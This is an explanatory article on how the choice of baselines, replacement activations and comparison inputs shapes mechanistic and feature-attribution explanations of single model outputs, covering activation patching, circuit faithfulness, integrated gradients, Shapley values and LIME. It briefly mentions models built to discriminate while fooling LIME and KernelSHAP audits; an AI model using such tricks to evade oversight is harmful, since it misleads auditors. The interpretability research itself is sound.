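# How the choice of comparison inputs shapes mechanistic explanations of a single model output

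## What goes into an explanation of one model output

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains the behavior of neural networks by their internal representations and computations. Many of its best-known results concern general abilities of a model, such as adding two numbers or recalling which city a landmark is in. Explaining one output is a narrower task. Someone who has to rely on a model's answer to a prompt, or investigate it, wants to know why the model gave that answer.

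*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a medical exam question as its example. A 35-year-old man with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, has leg pain that gets worse when his legs bear weight, and the model has to pick the most likely cause. In the paper's illustration, the model gives a probability of 0.81 to option A, avascular necrosis of the femoral head (death of bone tissue at the top of the thigh bone). The other options are a herniated disc, a narrowed hip joint and osteoporosis. A clinician who sees only the letter A cannot tell whether the model used the patient's history or a shortcut, such as a bias toward the first option.

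### Three kinds of answer

The clinician may want to know which parts of the input mattered. Input attribution methods give each input feature, such as the word "sarcoidosis", an attribution score that measures how much it contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines these scores only relative to a baseline, a single reference input that stands for "feature absent". The paper's reason is that when people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. The paper suggests an all-black image as the baseline for an image classifier, and zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words for a text model.

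An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know which components mattered to the output. A component is any part of the network that does some of the computation. Most of the methods below are for finding which ones mattered.

Someone affected by a decision may care more about which change to the prompt would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on automated decisions and European data protection law, describes the ideal explanation of this kind as the smallest change to the input values that produces a different result. Finding that change doesn't require looking inside the model. It does require a measure of distance between inputs, and the right measure depends on the case.

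All of these answers involve a comparison, and so do ordinary explanations between people. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not occur. They answer "Why P rather than Q?", where Q often goes unspoken. Explaining why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed is different from explaining why she opened the door rather than the window, even though the event is the same. Likewise, "why A rather than osteoporosis?" and "why A rather than a request for an X-ray?" are different questions about the same medical answer.

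### The model as a graph

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A stack of layers refines these vectors. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The sequence of activations across layers at one position is the residual stream, a running state for that token. Researchers also use "activation" for the output of a single component.

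Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A normalizing step then turns the logits into probabilities.

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and later components read from it. Researchers can therefore draw the whole model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever the output of one node feeds into another. Edges count as components too, since a method can test them one by one. Wu and Barez count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is still very small by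 current standards. A full list of what every edge carried would be accurate but too long to be useful. An explanation therefore has to be selective, and it usually takes the form of a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to produce a given behavior.

### The indirect object task

Researchers have tested many of their methods on one small task, indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject.

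To measure how well a model does, researchers subtract its logit, or score, for "John" from its logit for "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found that this logit difference averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and that the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name still received an average probability of only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. The logit difference leaves those words out and measures only how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", so a component that raises both names' scores about equally barely affects it.

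The explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use this signal to steer later attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other groups of heads play supporting roles or, surprisingly, make the right answer less likely.

### Patching and faithfulness

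The standard experiment for establishing that a head does this is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Run the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
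2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation, for instance the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one.
3. Record how far the logits have moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for every layer, or every component, of interest.

A large shift shows only that the chosen activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The Louvre prompt is a counterfactual prompt, a changed version of the explained prompt that supplies replacement activations (many papers call it the corrupted prompt), and it differs from the original only in the landmark. Components that encode that the sentence is in English, or that it is about a location, have much the same activations in both runs, so patching them has little effect even if the output depends on them heavily. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead locates where the model stores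 the language of the prompt, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates what determines which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

The effect of patching a component also depends on the state of the other components. Suppose that patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally cannot establish whether the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. The paper also reports a direct test of one such pair in the indirect object circuit, which it treats as exploratory. The Name Mover Head's effect stayed nearly the same when an S-Inhibition Head was changed, shifting by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

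Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test its faithfulness: how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. They leave the circuit alone, replace the activations of everything outside it, and see how much of the behavior remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the formula

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

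where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full network, and ∅ the network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a network with nothing left intact. The comparison therefore sets the zero point of the scale. Take a model with a logit difference of 3 and a circuit that reaches 2. If the fully replaced network scores 0, faithfulness is 0.67. If it scores −1, because the replacement activations favor the rival answer, faithfulness is 0.75. In practice a different replacement would change the circuit's own score as well.

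Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap in logit difference between circuit and model. Their circuit fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the performance. They also found a reason to treat such figures with caution. When they disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Judged by removal alone, the heads that normally supply the answer would have seemed nearly irrelevant.

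### One prompt or many

The indirect object circuit explains a capability, meaning what GPT-2 small does with sentences of this type in general, and the evidence for it consists of averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A method scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the dataset, and keeps enough of the top-ranked edges for the circuit to reach a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. This procedure doesn't check whether the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

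Suppose a model uses different edges on different prompts. On half the prompts it relies on edge *a*, which scores 1, and not on edge *b*, which scores 0. On the other half the scores are reversed. Both edges average 0.5 and both enter the circuit, which may then pass its faithfulness test on the whole dataset even though the model never uses the two edges together. This is a minor flaw when studying the general capability, but a worse one when explaining a single output, because half the explanation is false for that output.

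The worry applies even to the indirect object task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depend heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia, another small model, they depend on finer details of wording.

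Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the language of causal inference to distinguish average effects from explanations of one output. An average effect over a set of prompts shows whether changing A changes B. Explaining one output requires knowing whether changing A would have changed B for that particular input, which is harder to establish. Their example is a prompt that got a model to comply with a harmful request. If a certain change to the activations would have caused a refusal in that run, the finding holds for that run, and extending it to any other prompt takes further assumptions. Averaging also dilutes accidental high scores, so methods that look for a circuit behind a single prompt need another source of stability, such as paraphrases of the prompt.

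### The neighborhood

The alternatives with which a method compares the explained input, the one prompt, image or record whose output is in question, form its neighborhood. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a formal version for input attribution. Let *f* be the model and *x*₀ the explained input. Draw random perturbations ξ from a distribution *Z* and combine each with *x*₀ to get an altered input. The explanation is then the simple model *g*, usually a linear one, that best matches *f* over these altered inputs:

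$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here *G* is the class of simple models allowed, and ℓ measures the mismatch. The distribution *Z* is the neighborhood, and someone has to choose it. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying a neighborhood.

For example, suppose a filter flags any message that contains "free" or "winner", and a message contains both. If either word is deleted alone, the message stays flagged, so neither word seems to matter. If the message is instead compared with a blank one, which isn't flagged, the two words together account for the flag. Both results are correct for the same filter and message, and they differ because the comparison inputs differ.

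In explanations of language models, the neighborhood can be a set of inputs or a set of internal states. Researchers set it through several choices, including the input baseline and the replacement value, which they substitute for a component's activation. The replacement value can be zero, a mean, noise, or the value from a counterfactual prompt. Wang and colleagues rejected zero as arbitrary and used means over sentences with three unrelated names, because means over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If a researcher replaces a name with a random one, the experiment is about how the model chooses the correct name over a random name, not how it produces the correct name at all.

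The prompts that a method pools, or searches for a good circuit, also form a neighborhood, as do the edits that an investigator makes to a transcript (the recorded prompt or agent log). In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI investigator flags an unexpected behavior in a model's responses and then runs 5 to 15 experiments on it. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, runs the model many times on the edited version (resampling), and measures how much the behavior's rate changes. The investigator's judgment affects which edits are tried but not the measured rates, so a cause that no edit touches will go undetected. Attribution graphs, which trace influences between features in an interpretable stand-in for the model, use no explicit counterfactual prompt.

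Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want researchers to ask, before they infer any mechanism, how much of an interpretation depends on how they measured it. For a single output, this means asking how much of the explanation comes from the model and the input, and how much from the comparison. Finding that the same heads or words stand out under several reasonable neighborhoods of comparison inputs is evidence about the model. If they change with the neighborhood, each explanation may still be accurate, but only for the comparison its author chose.

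## Input baselines and the size of the neighborhood

Input attribution shows clearly how the choice of comparison affects an explanation, because the comparison is a term in the formula and the arithmetic is often simple enough to do by hand. Anyone who computes attribution scores has to choose a baseline and decide how far from the explained input to look. A method can test only near-copies of that input or go all the way to a blank one.

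### Eight methods in one framework

In the framework of Han and colleagues, a simple model *g* imitates the full model *f* over a neighborhood of inputs. The framework leaves open where the altered inputs come from and how to measure the mismatch between the two models (the loss). They prove that eight popular attribution methods differ only in these two choices. In all eight, *g* is linear, and its weights, one per feature, are the attribution scores.

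| Method | How it alters the explained input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| Gradients | adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | multiplies the whole input by a number approaching 1 | gradient matching |
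| LIME | sets random groups of features to zero, giving small groups more weight | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | sets random groups of features to zero, giving very small and very large groups more weight | squared error |
| Occlusion | sets one feature at a time to zero | squared error |

Squared error compares the outputs of *f* and *g*, while gradient matching compares their slopes, or how fast each output changes as the alteration changes. Some rows are the same method with neighborhoods of different sizes. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and as the noise shrinks it becomes the plain gradient. Integrated gradients likewise becomes gradient times input as its neighborhood shrinks.

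The versions in the last five rows also have an implicit baseline. Multiplying a pixel by zero makes it black, so they all treat black as "absent". Someone who thinks gray is a better stand-in has to change the procedure.

Adding noise and multiplying can rank features differently even in a linear model. Take *f* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the input (1, 4). The gradient gives scores of 3 and 1, so *x*₁ ranks first. Integrated gradients from zero gives 3 and 4, so *x*₂ ranks first. Han and colleagues count this against the multiplying methods, because they think a good explanation of a linear model should return its weights. But people can reasonably want either ranking, since the gradient shows which feature would move the output most if nudged, while integrated gradients shows which contributed most compared with zero.

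The framework fits text badly because words are discrete. Nothing lies halfway between "free" and "winner", so noise and scaling make sense only for the numbers that encode the words, and most of the resulting points don't correspond to any word. The paper concludes that none of the eight methods suits discrete inputs in general.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Since each method fits *f* over its own neighborhood, one would not expect any explanation to be best over all of them. Han and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let

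$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

This is the error left at the worst point of the input space by the best simple model available. Now suppose that an explanation *g*\* is accurate throughout one neighborhood *Z*₁, so that its loss there never exceeds some small ε. The theorem says that the same input *x*₀ has another neighborhood *Z*₂ for which

$$\max_{\xi \sim Z_2}\; \ell(f, g^{*}, x_0, \xi) \;\ge\; d(f, G)$$

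For the proof, we choose *Z*₂ to be the points on the straight line from *x*₀ to the point in the whole input space where *g*\* is most wrong. At that point, *g*\* is at least as wrong as the best simple model is at its own worst point, so the loss somewhere on the line is at least *d*.

For example, let *f*(*x*) = |*x*| for inputs between −2 and 2, and suppose we explain the output at *x* = 1 with a straight line. The line *g*\*(*x*) = *x* is exactly right between 0.5 and 1.5, but at −2 the model gives 2 and *g*\* gives −2, a squared error of 16. Once the neighborhood reaches −2, *g*\* does far worse than the best line for the whole range, which is the constant 1. That line is never off by more than 1, so *d* = 1.

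The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The point where the explanation fails can lie anywhere, even in a region no user cares about. The theorem concerns the largest error in a neighborhood, whereas the explanation is fitted to minimize the average error. If *f* is linear, then *d* = 0 and the bound is trivial. So the theorem rules out an explanation that works for every neighborhood, but only measurement can show whether two sensible neighborhoods give different explanations.

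The paper reports an experiment on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. The researchers explained its output for 100 records, then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with less change counting as better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Each method did best on the kind of alteration it was built from, so a researcher can determine which methods come out ahead by choosing the test.

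The no free lunch theorem also does not carry over to circuits. Its proof requires a simple function *g* that takes the same inputs as *f* and predicts *f*'s outputs. A circuit is a piece of *f* itself, and researchers test it by replacing activations in the rest of the network. The claim that there is no free lunch for circuits is therefore an analogy, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments on circuits.

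### Integrated gradients and the product example

The smallest neighborhood, the gradient at the explained input, can miss an important feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*) at *x* = 1. Going from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993. By *x* = 1, however, the curve has flattened and its slope is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the feature look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the explained input *x*:

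$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

A model that multiplies two numbers is enough to show what follows from this. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ and explain the output at (1, 1), which is 1. The gradient with respect to *x*₁ is just *x*₂. Along the line, *x*₂ moves steadily from its baseline value to 1, so its average is (1 + *x*₂′)/2. The scores are therefore

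$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(1 - x'_1)(1 + x'_2)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{(1 - x'_2)(1 + x'_1)}{2}$$

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

The model, the input and the output are the same in every row. From (0, 0), both features have to change before the output can rise, so they share the credit. From (1, 0), only *x*₂ changes, so it gets all the credit. From (−1, −1), the output is 1 at both ends of the line, so there is no difference to divide, and each feature's gradient averages to zero along it. Both features therefore score zero, even though raising either one slightly above 1 would raise the output. From (2, 0), *x*₁ falls from 2 to 1 and gets a negative score.

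Much of this comes from the factor in front of the integral, which is the feature's distance from its baseline value. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates this distance from the average gradient and points out that it gives more weight to features further from the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, even if the classifier recognizes a penguin by its black back.

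The choice of baseline also affects attributions in linear models, which the no-free-lunch theorem does not cover. In these models, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value, so people who agree on the weights can still report different attributions if they use different baselines.

### Three kinds of Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Let the players join one at a time, in every possible order. Each player's share is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players and the output as the payoff:

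$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* have joined. A theorem from 1953 shows that this is the only division with certain attractive properties, and supporters of Shapley explanations often cite it. But a model can't run on half an input, so someone has to decide what *v*(*S*) means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that people had made this decision in several ways while using one name for the result. Three of the definitions are:

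$$\begin{aligned}
\text{single baseline:} \quad & v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}) \\
\text{random baseline:} \quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\, f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}) \\
\text{conditional:} \quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[\,f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The single-baseline version fills in the missing features from one reference input. The random-baseline version fills them in from many references drawn from a distribution *D*, such as the training data, and averages the resulting outputs. The conditional version averages the model's output over only the records that already agree with the explained input on the features in *S*, without combining features from different inputs.

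To see them differ, suppose the data contain only the records (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, so the two features always agree. The explained input is (1, 1). The table gives the scores for the product *x*₁*x*₂ and for a second model that returns *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂.

| Shapley value | Scores for *x*₁*x*₂ | Scores for *x*₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Random baseline, real records | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
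| Random baseline, features shuffled independently | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional, real records | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The totals differ because each version starts from a different reference output. Sundararajan and Najmi use the product to show that shuffling the features changes the answer, because the average output is 0.5 over the real records and 0.25 over the shuffled ones. The bottom right cell is more troubling because the conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model never reads. It does this because knowing *x*₂ tells you *x*₁.

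The same thing happened with real data when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave nonzero scores to the other seven too. The single-baseline scores for those seven were zero. The conditional scores also depended on rounding, which gave some patients exactly the same values. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, no two patients shared a value, and all ten features got identical scores. Counting patients with similar values as matches fixes this, but the scores then changed with the chosen threshold for similarity.

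Researchers disagree about which version is right. Sarpong and Commey describe one camp, led by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, which says that conditional values confuse correlation with causation. Another, represented by Aas, Jullum and Løland, objects that mixing features from different records produces inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the example above. Both objections are fair, and the choice depends on what the user wants to know. An auditor who asks which inputs a model used can't accept a score for an input the model ignores, but a statistician who asks what each fact reveals about the likely prediction may accept one.

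*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves that Shapley values and LIME can credit irrelevant features even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. To illustrate the argument, suppose a model returns *x*₁ when a switch is off and *x*₃ when it is on. The switch is on half the time, and *x*₁ and *x*₃ both average zero. For a record with the switch off and *x*₁ = *x*₃ = 1, the output is 1, and changing *x*₃ alone would not alter it. Yet *x*₃ gets a Shapley score of 0.25. In half of the orders in which features are added, *x*₃ comes before the switch, so the calculation still allows a 50% chance that the switch is on and includes a part of the model that this record never used.

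Even with one fixed baseline, a choice remains about how to get from there to the explained input. Integrated gradients changes all the features together, while the Shapley value switches them one by one. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two agree whenever the model is a plain product of its features, so the earlier table for *x*₁*x*₂ holds for both. They part ways on a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. At (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives *x*₂ the whole credit, because *x*₂ is the smaller number all along the line. The single-baseline Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, which doesn't follow from their own definition.)

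### How much the choice matters in practice

Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee as showing that a zero baseline and a mean baseline can give integrated gradients scores with opposite signs for most features of the same input. Their survey gives no counts, but this could happen in a linear model, where a pixel with value 0.3 and weight 1 scores +0.3 against a baseline of 0 and −0.2 against a mean of 0.5. The score changes sign for every pixel that is darker than average but not fully black.

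*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The baselines are a black image, a uniform image of average color and a blurred copy of the photograph. The resulting pixel rankings are scored with DiffID, a test that rewards a ranking if adding the top pixels quickly raises the model's confidence and deleting them quickly lowers it.

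| Method | Black | Mean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary integrated gradients scores almost twice as well with a blurred baseline as with a black one. The score of the spectral method, which replaces the straight line with a different path, varies much less. The best baseline depends on the method, since black is the best of the three for the spectral method but the worst for the ordinary one. The ranking of the methods also depends on the baseline, and guided integrated gradients comes out slightly ahead with the mean baseline. Similar scores across baselines show only that the resulting pixel rankings are about equally good, and those rankings could still pick out different pixels.

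The tests also use comparison inputs. Deleting a pixel means replacing it with something else, and Sarpong and Commey warn that the deletion score depends on the replacement. For text, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zeros, an average, a padding token and a mask token as baselines. Zeros did best on one test and the mask token on another. The choice of replacement also matters for connections inside a network. *FlyHack* (2026), which studies a model of the fly visual system, found that on some measures integrated gradients from zero matched the effect of zeroing a connection far better than the effect of replacing it in other ways.

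LIME sets the size of the neighborhood with a kernel width, σ. For an image, it cuts the picture into regions, blanks out random groups of them, and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. It weights each altered picture by *e*^(−*k*/σ²), where *k* is the number of blanked regions, so when σ is small, only pictures very close to the original have much influence on the fit. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that this weighting is equivalent to blanking each region independently with a probability that depends on σ. By its formula, about 49% of the regions are blanked in a typical picture at σ = 5, 27% at σ = 1 and 2% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the default for images, the chance that any given region is blanked is about one in nine million.

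The default therefore gives the most weight to pictures that LIME almost never samples. With 20 regions, a picture with one blank region gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a picture with half of them blank gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two in 100,000 random pictures have fewer than two blank regions. With such small weights, a penalty that pulls all the scores toward zero dominates the fit, and any remaining differences between the scores are due to chance.

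Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet images, running LIME ten times on each with different random seeds. They compared the 20 highest-scoring regions between runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. At the default width, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples per image, so two runs shared only about 11 of their top 20 regions. The linear model also explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's output.

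A second experiment, reported in *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022), varied the width for one record in a dataset of wines. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. At a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a score of zero. At 0.75, the default for tabular data, it ranked the features, and at 100 it ranked them differently.

These results mix two problems that call for different responses. If two random seeds give different scores, at least one set is a bad estimate, and more samples or better sampling will help. Scores from two neighborhood widths may differ and both be accurate, because changing the width changes what the scores measure, so more computation won't make them agree.

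### Attempts to remove the arbitrary baseline

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, move the reference from the input to the output. Instead of guessing which image contains no information, they start from a prediction that expresses no preference, with equal probability for every class. Statisticians call this the maximum-entropy distribution. The method works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the explained image and record its class probabilities *p*.
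2. Find the shortest route from *p* to the uniform distribution *q*, with distance defined as 2 arccos Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), and mark waypoints along it.
3. Change the image in small steps so that the classifier's predictions follow the waypoints.
4. Add up the gradients of the class score along the series of images, as integrated gradients does along its straight line.

Across six ImageNet classifiers, the method improved most clearly on the Magnitude Aligned Scoring test and was competitive on the others. Users no longer have to choose between black, gray and blurred baselines. But the series of images still ends in a baseline, and the scores add up to the difference in the model's output between the explained image and that last image. An algorithm finds this baseline, and the step sizes and smoothing settings affect which image it finds.

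"No preference" also depends on how one divides the outcomes. A uniform distribution gives "penguin" a probability of 0.001 across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but 0.5 if the only outcomes are "penguin" and "anything else". Martino and Tschiatschek sensibly allow users with a particular contrast in mind to choose another reference, such as a tie between two classes.

Other proposals drop the blank reference and compare the input only with its near neighbors. One version of GLIME adds Gaussian noise to the image, so the user doesn't have to pick a reference image but still has to set the width of the noise. Gaudel and colleagues take a similar approach so that the scores converge to the gradient, rather than to zero, as the width shrinks. This doesn't help with a random forest, because its output is piecewise constant and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

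Amoukou and Brunel go further and score records in groups rather than separately. Their method retrains the model without each feature in turn and measures how much worse it predicts each record. It then groups the records for which the same features matter, and gives every record the average scores of its group. If a model has a switch that selects one of two halves, this keeps the unused half out of the explanation, provided that the groups separate records that use different halves. The method needs a clustering method and a measure of similarity instead of a baseline. Because it relies on retrained models and on the true answers, its scores describe which features help to predict records of this type, not why one particular model gave one particular output.

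### The baseline as part of the question

Perhaps the search for a neutral baseline is a mistake. If people explain an event by contrast with something that did not happen, a baseline is the "rather than" part of the question, and the answer should change when the question does. Sarpong and Commey take this view. They call dependence on the baseline "the correct behaviour", and consider it a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution.

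A loan decision is a favorable example for this view. Suppose a lender's model adds an applicant's income in thousands to five times their years of credit history, and approves scores of 60 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and two years of history scores 40 and is turned down. The average approved applicant has an income of 45 and ten years of history. Against that baseline, income accounts for 15 points of the shortfall and history for 40. If the baseline is instead a borderline applicant who was approved with an income of 50 and two years of history, income accounts for all 20 missing points and history for none. The first comparison shows how the applicant differs from typical borrowers, and the second shows one way to get the loan. Both are correct, and a person who knows the baseline can tell which comparison they are looking at.

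Sundararajan and Najmi go a step further and suggest giving the baseline the applicant's own value for anything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that the explanation mentions only things they can change. This is useful to a borrower, but it could also be used to hide discrimination. A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero regardless of how the model uses it. If the model marks down young people, a rejected 22-year-old who is compared with another 22-year-old won't learn this from the explanation, and the lender could mislead almost everyone even while disclosing the full baseline.

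Model builders can also exploit artificial comparison inputs to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues on models that discriminate on real records but not on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. The resulting explanations show no sign of the discrimination.

In medicine, the right contrast is sometimes clear. Someone who asks why a classifier called a scan diseased usually means "rather than healthy", so the natural baseline is the same patient's scan without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that with a perfect baseline of this kind, integrated gradients gives nonzero scores only to the diseased parts of the image, and it bounds the error when the healthy version is slightly inaccurate.

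The proof offers limited reassurance, because the two images are identical everywhere else and identical pixels score zero by construction. If the classifier had relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, the label would also score zero, because it appears in both images. The classifier would then call the healthy version diseased too, and the scores would add up to almost zero, as they did for *x*₁*x*₂ with the baseline (−1, −1). That total would be the warning sign, so anyone who reports such scores should also report the model's output at the baseline.

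The contrastive view is least helpful when nobody knows which contrast is right. Suppose an investigator wants to know which words in a prompt led a language model to write something suspicious. The usual baselines for text are rows of zeros, average word vectors and padding tokens. A zero baseline can help explain why the model wrote this rather than what it would have written after a string of vectors that encode no words, but that isn't what the investigator wants to know. The model has probably never encountered such an input either, so its output there may reflect little that it learned. A rewritten prompt is a better contrast, but there are many ways to rewrite a prompt, and choosing one already assumes something about which part mattered. Stating the baseline lets others reproduce the result, but it doesn't make the result relevant to the investigator's question.

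Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the random-baseline version when no single baseline stands out. Averaging prevents a researcher from picking the baseline that suits them, but it can produce an answer that fits none of the comparisons. For *x*₁*x*₂, the baseline (1, 0) gives all the credit to *x*₂ and the baseline (0, 1) gives it all to *x*₁, while their average is an even split. Showing the separate results and what they have in common would be more informative. If a word gets a high score against every baseline that a reasonable person might choose, the investigator can place some trust in that result without deciding which contrast is right. If the sign of the score changes between baselines, the investigator should report that the direction of the word's effect depends on the comparison.

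Even with a well-chosen baseline, the scores may not be suited to their intended use. Sarpong and Commey cite an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which they summarize as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness to the model. With the (−1, −1) baseline, for example, both scores are zero. They are complete because they add up to the difference in output, but they are useless for predicting the effect of a small change to either input.

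To make attributions easier to judge, the survey ends with a checklist. A study that reports attribution scores should state:

1. the model, and the exact number that the scores explain, such as a logit or a probability;
2. what counts as a feature, and any smoothing or rescaling before display;
3. the baseline, or the distribution of baselines;
4. what "absent" means for a feature, or how the method draws its altered inputs;
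5. the path from baseline to input, or the way of sampling groups of features;
6. which formal properties, such as completeness, the method has and lacks;
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty;
8. whether the scores change when one randomizes the model's weights or its training labels, as they should;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failures that could affect this case.

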